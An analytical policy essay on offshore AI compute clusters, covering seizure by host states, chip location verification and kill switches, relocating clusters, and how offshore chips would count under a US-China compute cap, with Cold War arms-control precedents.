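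Investment treaties often let the owner of seized chips take the host country to international arbitration. China has such treaties with Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and the UAE. Of those four, only Singapore has a comparable agreement with the United States, although an American company may be able to use another country's treaty by owning the site through a subsidiary in that country. A Chinese lab that rents chips would have a weaker claim than their owner, because arbitrators might not count a short lease as an investment.

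Many treaties make exceptions for essential security, but these may not cover everything a host seizes. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite spectrum contract with the company Devas, citing military needs. An arbitration tribunal accepted the security defense for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for expropriating the rest. A host that seized a whole campus to stop one training run might likewise owe compensation for the chips that were doing other work.

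A state can also respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and directed only at the state that broke its obligation. Freezing chips is easier to justify than using them because it is easier to reverse. The limit on targets creates a problem when the chips belong to a Singaporean company and only the customer is Chinese, since seizing them would injure Singapore as well.

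None of these rules is quick. AerCap waited more than three years for its judgment in London, much longer than a training run would take.

### What a seizer gets

If Malaysia seized ByteDance's planned cluster with all 36,000 B200s installed, it would have 500 racks in a building that already had the power and cooling they need. It would have to keep both running, because the liquid-cooled racks shut down soon after the coolant stops flowing. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site needs about 72 megawatts. The national utility could supply that power for as long as the government wished, but a rival or a private landlord could not guarantee the supply.

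The internal network is as valuable as the chips, because without it the 36,000 accelerators are only separate machines. Training needs little outside connection once the data has arrived, so cutting the site's internet cables would not stop a run that the host had already started. To start one, the host would first have to gain control of the machines. The site has 9,000 computing trays, 18 to a rack, and a departing operator could leave every one locked with a password. Thirty technicians each resetting 20 trays a day by hand would need 15 days, while cooperative staff with the passwords could unlock them all in an afternoon.

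Spare parts would matter less than they did for the Russian airlines. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 220 of them from faulty accelerators or their memory. At the same rate, a 36,000-chip cluster would have about nine such faults a day. A restart often clears the fault, but even if each one destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose 1% of its chips in 37 days and under 5% in 184 days. The host could fill the gaps by taking parts from a few racks. Pumps, cables and network switches would also fail, and some would be harder to replace.

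Nvidia's software would keep working without Nvidia's permission. The programs that let developers use the chips run offline, and the most common training framework is open source. The host would lose updates, security fixes and the engineers Nvidia sends when a large system develops unusual faults. Losing these could cause serious problems in the first weeks, while a new team was learning to run such a large cluster, and again after a year or two.

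Skilled people are probably the scarcest resource. The local technicians who maintain the cluster might stay, especially if the government paid or ordered them to. But few host countries have a team that has trained a model near the frontier, and the Chinese lab's own researchers would be in Beijing.

The lab's work would be mostly out of the host's reach. A half-trained model is lost from the chips' memory when the power fails, and the saved copies are useless without the encryption keys, which an engineer in Beijing could delete in seconds. The host might get the model if it took over the running machines without warning and with the operator's help. Otherwise it would start from nothing or from a public model such as Kimi K3. A single rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory and K3's weights take up 1.4, so the cluster could run at least 500 copies. That would let the host serve a good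 model to millions of people even if it couldn't train a frontier model.

### Checking a chip's location and switching it off

Location verification would make it harder to move chips secretly. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key that only that chip holds. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would receive a reply from a chip in Shenzhen about 26 milliseconds after sending its message. The method fails if someone extracts the key or disconnects the chip, though an inspector could treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

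Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, starting with the Blackwell generation. Customers can choose whether to install it, so smugglers presumably wouldn't.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make verification compulsory. Its original text would require location checks on advanced chips before export, starting six months after it became law, and would make exporters report signs of diversion or tampering. Congress could also add such a requirement to the annual defense act.

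But location checks would say nothing about a seizure in place. Chips that Malaysia had taken over in Johor would still answer from Johor.

Remote disabling would stop a seizer from using the chips, but it is much more controversial. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports location checks, has said he also wants a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed that chips should work only for a limited amount of computing before they needed a fresh license, signed with the manufacturer's key. Whoever seized a cluster could then use it only until its licenses ran out. Chipmaking offers a loose precedent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

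Nvidia opposes kill switches. China's internet regulator summoned the company on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who stole the means to use them could disable hospitals or power grids along with AI labs. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could turn off.

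A kill switch in the chips would remove most of a host country's reason to seize a cluster, and it would let Washington stop a forbidden Chinese run without anyone's cooperation. But for that reason, no Chinese lab would choose to depend on such chips, and Gulf governments might regret having paid for them. A license that needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing would be fairer under a cap, but either government could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. These designs would take years to matter, because the chips now in Johor and Abu Dhabi would not have them.

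### Moving 36,000 chips

The home state could instead bring the hardware back. Each rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so 500 racks weigh about 680 tonnes. Network equipment, cooling units and crates might bring the load to 1,000 tonnes, or about ten flights of a large cargo plane. Moving that weight is a small problem compared with taking the cluster apart and making it work again.

The best-documented fast installation is xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived and that the whole project took 122 days. CoreWeave took three months in early 2025, which is a reasonable slow case. The disconnection and transport times below are guesses.

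| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect, drain and crate 500 racks | 10 days | 25 days |
| Transport | 5 days by air | 20 days by sea |
| Install and test | 19 days | 90 days |
| **Total** | **34 days** | **135 days** |

Both totals assume that an empty hall with 72 megawatts of power and liquid cooling is already available at home. If one has to be built first, the move could take a year or more.

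| | 10^26 operations finished | 5 × 10^26 operations finished |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chips where they stand | Day 37 | Day 184 |
| Fast move, then train | Day 71 | Day 218 |
| Slow move, then train | Day 172 | Day 319 |

Moving first makes sense only if the lab expects to lose the cluster. For the larger run, even the slow move would be better than staying if the lockout came before about day 131, assuming as before that a locked-out Chinese lab needs 30 days to resume on 30,000 H100e at home. But the lab would need the operator and the host to cooperate, and if they were willing to let the chips leave for China, they probably weren't about to lock the lab out.

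Export permits are another obstacle. In a breakout, Washington would not license shipping B200s from Malaysia to China. Malaysia's 2025 rule also requires 30 days' notice before exporting high-performance American AI chips, and in that time the cluster could do four-fifths of a run of 10^26 operations. An American company moving its chips to Texas would not need an American export license, but Malaysian customs could still hold them.

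Removing the chips would also be hard to hide. The grid operator would see 72 megawatts of demand disappear, and neighbors would see a convoy of trucks. If the chips had location verification, they would all stop responding to location checks in the same week. Smugglers avoid detection by moving a few servers at a time or diverting them before they are installed, but that takes months and would have to start long before the breakout.

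### Who would gain usable compute

The host country gains the most from a seizure. It already controls the site, and 90,000 H100e would be a huge addition for a country like Malaysia. How much of that compute the host could use for its own breakout depends on its engineers. The UAE could at least attempt a large run, while Malaysia would more likely serve public models or invite a foreign lab to use the cluster. If that lab were the rival of the one that lost the cluster, the seizure would add to one side's compute as well as reducing the other's.

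The United States would gain almost nothing by bringing its companies' hardware home, because a lab could resume its run on chips already in the country. The reason to move chips would be to keep a host country from using them, but destroying them or removing a few essential parts would be quicker. China would gain more from each chip because it has fewer good ones, but its companies can't bring home chips they only rent.

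A rival can usually cut off a company's offshore chips but not use them itself. Washington might persuade Malaysia to cut the power to a Chinese lab's cluster, and either the United States or China could sabotage a site or attack it, as Iran did in the Gulf. None of this would add chips to the attacker's own training run. Shutting down the Malaysian cluster would remove about 3% of the 3 million H100e available to Chinese companies, though it may be their largest connected cluster. The exception is compute that a company rents in the rival country. If a Chinese lab trains on Oracle's chips in the United States, Washington could end the lease and have an American lab using the same chips the next day.

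## Whether offshore compute counts toward a national cap

None of the main proposals for a US-Chinese limit on AI clearly settles which country's total should include a chip in a third country. Most avoid the question by limiting what companies do with chips rather than how many chips a country has. If negotiators did set national limits on chips, they would argue about the counting rule as much as the limit, because a country whose companies rent a lot of compute abroad can have twice as much under one rule as under another.

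### What the proposals cover

Draft treaties on compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

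Their draft limits individual training runs and sets no national quota of chips. It bans new runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 used in earlier estimates. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would pass 10^24 operations in about nine hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even in a third country.

Each member's duties extend to its "jurisdiction", which the draft doesn't define. A state plainly has jurisdiction over a data center on its own soil, and the United States and China both claim some jurisdiction over their companies' work abroad. If the term covers only territory, Malaysia alone would be responsible for a ByteDance training run in Johor, but if it also covers companies' work abroad, China would have to prevent the run too.

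The commentary on restricted research tends to support the broad reading. In its example, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third, and each state is responsible for its part. The article on training has no such clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes its inspection procedure, is clearer because it covers both a state's territory and any other place under the state's "jurisdiction or control".

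Members must also put every cluster larger than 16 H100e in a declared facility and register its location and chips within 120 days. If Malaysia joined, it would register ByteDance's cluster. If Malaysia stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell the country more chips, but the chips already in Johor might not be registered anywhere. Companies from non-member states could still rent monitored chips inside member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban this.

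The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published two sets of proposals in 2026. The more modest set followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. One option in the project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it mostly publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

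These percentages apply to a company's compute, and the proposal doesn't mention data centers abroad. If the rule covered all the compute of a company with 100 units at home and 20 abroad, the company could use 6 units for capability research. If the rule covered only the home units, the company could use 5 of those and all 20 abroad, about four times as much. AI Futures Project does warn that an international version would have to deal with unmonitored "dark compute" outside the agreement, and that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while. That assumes everyone knows which chips belong to which country.

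The group's other proposal, "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would deliberately put chips abroad. The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence until 2040. The United States would build new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, according to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centers without attacking its homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running.

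If compute were counted by location, most of this American compute would count as Mongolia's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from another research group, gives the plan's 2040 shares as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Those shares must therefore be based on ownership or control. Countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of their rivals' reach. The United States would hold 80% of these chips, China 8% and everyone else 12%, the same split as before the deal. If both sides destroyed the exposed data centers, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

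Plan A has no procedure for deciding which account a disputed chip belongs in. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for leaving disagreements between governments to bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to handle disputes case by case, and that this would still be better than no deal. Governments would also have to move the chips abroad. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that American data centers are private property and that courts would hear their owners' claims. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host another country's designated targets.

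The United States has written a rule that counted compute by both destination and owner, though not for a treaty. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department has since mostly rescinded, capped chip exports to a large middle tier of countries. It also required American hyperscalers to keep at least 50% of their installed compute in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The rule was meant to keep the largest training runs in the United States and trusted partner countries, and it did not cap American compute.

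### Counting the same chips four ways

Suppose companies from country A own 100 units of compute at home and 20 abroad. Companies from country B own 15 at home and 3 abroad, and companies from other countries own 10. B's companies rent 5 of the units A's companies own abroad and 8 of the 10 owned by other countries' companies. The units abroad and the other countries' 10 are all in third countries, so 33 of the world's 148 units are outside both A and B.

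| Counting rule | A's total | B's total | A's lead | Units in neither total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 33 |
| Owner | 120 | 18 | 6.7 to 1 | 10 |
| End user | 115 | 31 | 3.7 to 1 | 2 |
| Whichever is highest | 120 | 31 | 3.9 to 1 | 2 |

The last row adds up to 151 units, three more than exist, because it counts the 5 units that B rents from A twice and leaves out 2 others. B relies on foreign chips for about half of what it can use, and China for roughly a third, so the example somewhat exaggerates the effect on the Chinese side.

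**Territory** is the easiest rule to check, since inspectors need to search only two countries. It favors B, which would report less than half of the compute its companies can use, while A would report 87%.

**Ownership** counts A's offshore chips toward A's total but leaves B's rentals out of B's. B gains again, and 5 units that B is using count toward A's total. A's lead is the same as under the territory rule, so switching between these two rules would change how much room each country has under a fixed limit but not the gap between them.

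Counting by **end use** helps A, because B's total rises to 31 and A no longer counts the units it rents to B. The rule leaves out only the 2 units that other countries' companies use themselves. But inspectors would need to know who is using every large cluster, which even some cloud companies may not know.

Each government would want its own compute counted by territory, which gives the lowest total in both cases. It would want the highest total for its rival, so A would press for counting B's compute by end user and B would press for counting A's by owner. A rule that uses the highest figure for each country would give both governments what they want for the other side. B would probably resist this rule more, since its total would be twice the territorial figure, while A's would rise by only a fifth.

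The counts also correspond to different stages of a breakdown. On the first day of a breakout, while every lease still works, the end-user totals are the best measure of the compute each side can use. If A then locked out B's companies and persuaded other countries' operators to do the same, B would have only the 18 units its companies own. If the host states later seized all foreign-owned chips, A and B would have only the chips on their own territory. A negotiator who mainly fears a quick surprise run should therefore care most about end use, while one who expects a long race afterwards should care more about ownership and location.

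### How companies could lower the count

A company can get around a territorial rule just by building its next site abroad. If A's companies doubled their stock in a year and put all the new chips abroad, A would still report 100 units, but its companies would have 235 to use, after subtracting the 5 they rent to B.

Companies could get around an ownership rule by selling chips and renting them back. A's companies could sell their 20 offshore units to a Gulf investment fund and rent back the 15 they use. A's total would fall to 100, but no program would stop. A change of ownership could also add chips to a country's total. If G42 became a US company by its April 2027 deadline, its chips in Abu Dhabi would become American-owned without being moved. Inspectors would also have to decide who really owned hardware that a customer had mostly paid for, as Alibaba's unit may have done at Megaspeed.

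An end-user rule would encourage companies to hide their compute use through subsidiaries and resellers. It would also need to define "user", since an American lab may use a chip in Johor to answer questions for a Thai bank. The sensible choice is the company that decides which programs run, here the lab. Idle chips have no user, so the rule would have to assign them to their owner.

Short leases would be easy to miss if the treaty counted each company's average use over a year. A lab that rented 90,000 H100e for 37 days could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, yet its average for the year would be only about 9,100 H100e. The treaty would have to count each company's peak use, or at least its average use over a period much shorter than a training run.

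Taking the highest figure closes most of these loopholes, but it discourages trade between the two countries. A's companies would stop renting to B's, since the same chips would add to both totals. If they sold the 5 units to a Singaporean firm that kept B's companies as tenants, A's total would fall to 115 and B would lose no compute. Washington would have less direct control over those chips because their operator would no longer be American.

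### The Soviet tanks beyond the Urals

Governments have already tried a limit that depended on location. On November 19, 1990, 16 NATO members and 6 members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, other armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each weapon in that area counted toward its owner's limit, so the United States had to count its tanks in Germany but not those in Texas.

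Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. If they had stayed, it would have had to destroy most of them. The move broke no commitment, but NATO considered it contrary to the spirit of the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

*The CFE Treaty*, a US congressional text, attributes the move to unilateral Soviet cuts, withdrawal agreements with four Central European countries, and Moscow's wish to avoid destroying equipment. American officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment, but more than half of those had left Europe by the time of signing. The transfers also reduced the number of inspections NATO could carry out on Soviet soil, by an amount that surprised American officials,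 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

The Soviet Union also reassigned some army equipment to coastal defense units and argued that the treaty didn't count weapons held by naval forces. Many Western governments, including that of the United States, suspended ratification. The 22 signatories settled both disputes at an extraordinary conference in Vienna on June 14, 1991, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

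In the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces from the equipment beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. The total, 14,500, was about a quarter of what it had moved, and other countries had no right to inspect the destruction. Russia later announced that it had finished, and NATO's members confirmed this. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) set separate ceilings for the reassigned weapons, such as 813 tanks for coastal defense and 120 for naval infantry.

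A compute treaty could adopt similar fixes. Negotiators could count chips as of a date before the talks became public, so that nobody would gain by moving them at the last minute. They could also set a separate ceiling for offshore compute. In the example, A would have one limit for its 100 units at home and another for the 15 to 20 it owns or uses abroad. B would have one limit for its 15 units at home and another for the 16 it uses abroad.

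However, a territorial loophole is much more serious for chips than for tanks. A tank beyond the Urals had to travel back to Europe by rail before it could fight there, and NATO's satellites might detect it on the way. A chip just outside the counted area can be used over a network the same day. Companies wouldn't need to move old chips, because they could send new ones abroad. The Western governments recovered a quarter of the loss because Moscow still wanted them to ratify the treaty. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have that leverage over the other once a compute treaty was in force.

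### Inspecting data centers in third countries

Any rule that counts offshore chips requires inspectors in countries that did not negotiate the limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which only the United States and the Soviet Union signed, is a precedent. American missiles covered by the treaty were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, so the United States made a separate agreement with those five allies to let Soviet inspectors in.

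Those inspectors visited military bases where American forces operated the missiles. In Malaysia, inspectors would visit private buildings where a Singaporean company might run machines for Chinese and European customers in adjoining halls. The Malaysian government would probably need a new law to give foreign inspectors a right of entry and to protect the other customers' secrets.

Inspections of commercial sites are common in other industries. Chemical weapons inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

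Under MIRI's draft, a member state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must first approve the inspection unanimously, and at the start its only members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own suspected sites abroad, such as a Chinese cluster in Malaysia or an American one in Abu Dhabi. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it. A treaty covering compute hosted in third countries would do better to copy that rule.

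The veto matters less at declared sites, where the draft requires continuous monitoring. Some host states might accept monitoring without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip industry. A hedging government such as Malaysia's might prefer such an arrangement to full membership.

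Large offshore clusters should be easier to locate than to attribute to an owner or user. Under MIRI's timetable, authorities would locate every cluster above 10,000 H100e on the first day and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth. ByteDance's planned Malaysian site would fall in the first group and its chips in Norway in the second. Satellites and power records can reveal a building, but not whose chips are inside. To establish that, inspectors need company registers and loan documents if they count by owner, and the operator's customer records if they count by end user.

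Checking what the chips are doing is harder still. Billing records give a ceiling on the operations in a run, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only such totals isn't enough. MIRI's draft would let inspectors ask operators to declare each job and then rerun some jobs to check the declarations. If a Chinese lab were renting the cluster, a team that might include Americans would see its code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that added hardware and a data center verified by both sides could make such checks workable within a few years. The summary of Plan A estimates that this would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

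A cheaper method is to connect the chips with slow cables, so that they can still serve users but ordinary training is impractical. This works less well against reinforcement learning, because most of the chips only generate attempts, which is much like serving users.

The host state's law would require cloud companies to report their large customers, including each customer's ultimate parent company, peak use and total use. They would also report planned moves of AI chips, since MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer. AI Futures Project wants auditors inside AI companies to have roughly the same access as an employee. Auditors with similar access to a neocloud could compare its customer list with its payments and network logs, and would have a fair chance of noticing if, for example, a small Singaporean tenant was working for a large Beijing lab.

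The operator's staff could also report violations. MIRI's draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A technician in Johor would need both protections, since the employer, the customer and perhaps the local government might all want the lease to continue.

A host state also needs a way to punish an operator that lies. The obvious penalty is to refuse the operator new chips, but as long as most good chips depend on American technology, the United States could do this much more easily than China. China would therefore have reason to insist that a joint body decide when to impose the penalty.

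### Capping training runs instead of chips

Limiting the size of training runs avoids much of the argument about ownership. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a ByteDance run of 5 × 10^26 breaks it whether the run takes place in Johor, Norway or Beijing, and whoever owns the chips. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without limiting the number of warheads.

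A limit on runs may also be easier for both countries to accept. An equal chip limit of 50 units would make A give up more than half its compute, while B could keep growing under most counting rules. Unequal limits would require B to agree to stay behind. An equal limit on runs requires neither concession. It also lets companies keep using their chips to serve customers, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues chose to monitor chips rather than remove them.

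The main objection is that the chips still exist when the agreement fails. ByteDance's planned cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 37 days, probably before either government had decided how to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout could take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They accept the shorter warning time because they expect good monitoring and a firm response to make up for it.

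The warning time would also shrink if the number of chips kept growing. With 100 times as many chips working as one cluster, the 37-day run would take nine hours. Forethought makes a related criticism of Plan A, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033. Forethought reads the plan's estimates as implying that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an acceleration that would have taken a year without that growth could take two weeks.

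Forethought instead leans toward halting hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, at least at first. Governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centers already in use. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. MIRI's draft partly addresses the growing stock of chips by letting the Executive Council limit yearly production.

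Better methods also weaken a limit on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^25 at the start. This is why their draft also restricts research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

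A limit on runs also requires more frequent inspection abroad than a limit on chips. Inspectors could check an inventory of chips every three months, but they would have to check a rented cluster's jobs every week, and the host government would have to allow this.

A limit on training runs also doesn't settle who is responsible for a breach. If a Chinese lab trained a forbidden model in Malaysia on Microsoft's chips, China could blame the host country for allowing it, Malaysia could blame the operator, and the United States could blame the customer. A treaty could hold all three governments responsible, which would give each of them a reason to look for breaches. It would still need a register of every large cluster's location, owner, operator and user, so that inspectors knew which operator could stop a run and which governments were responsible for it.
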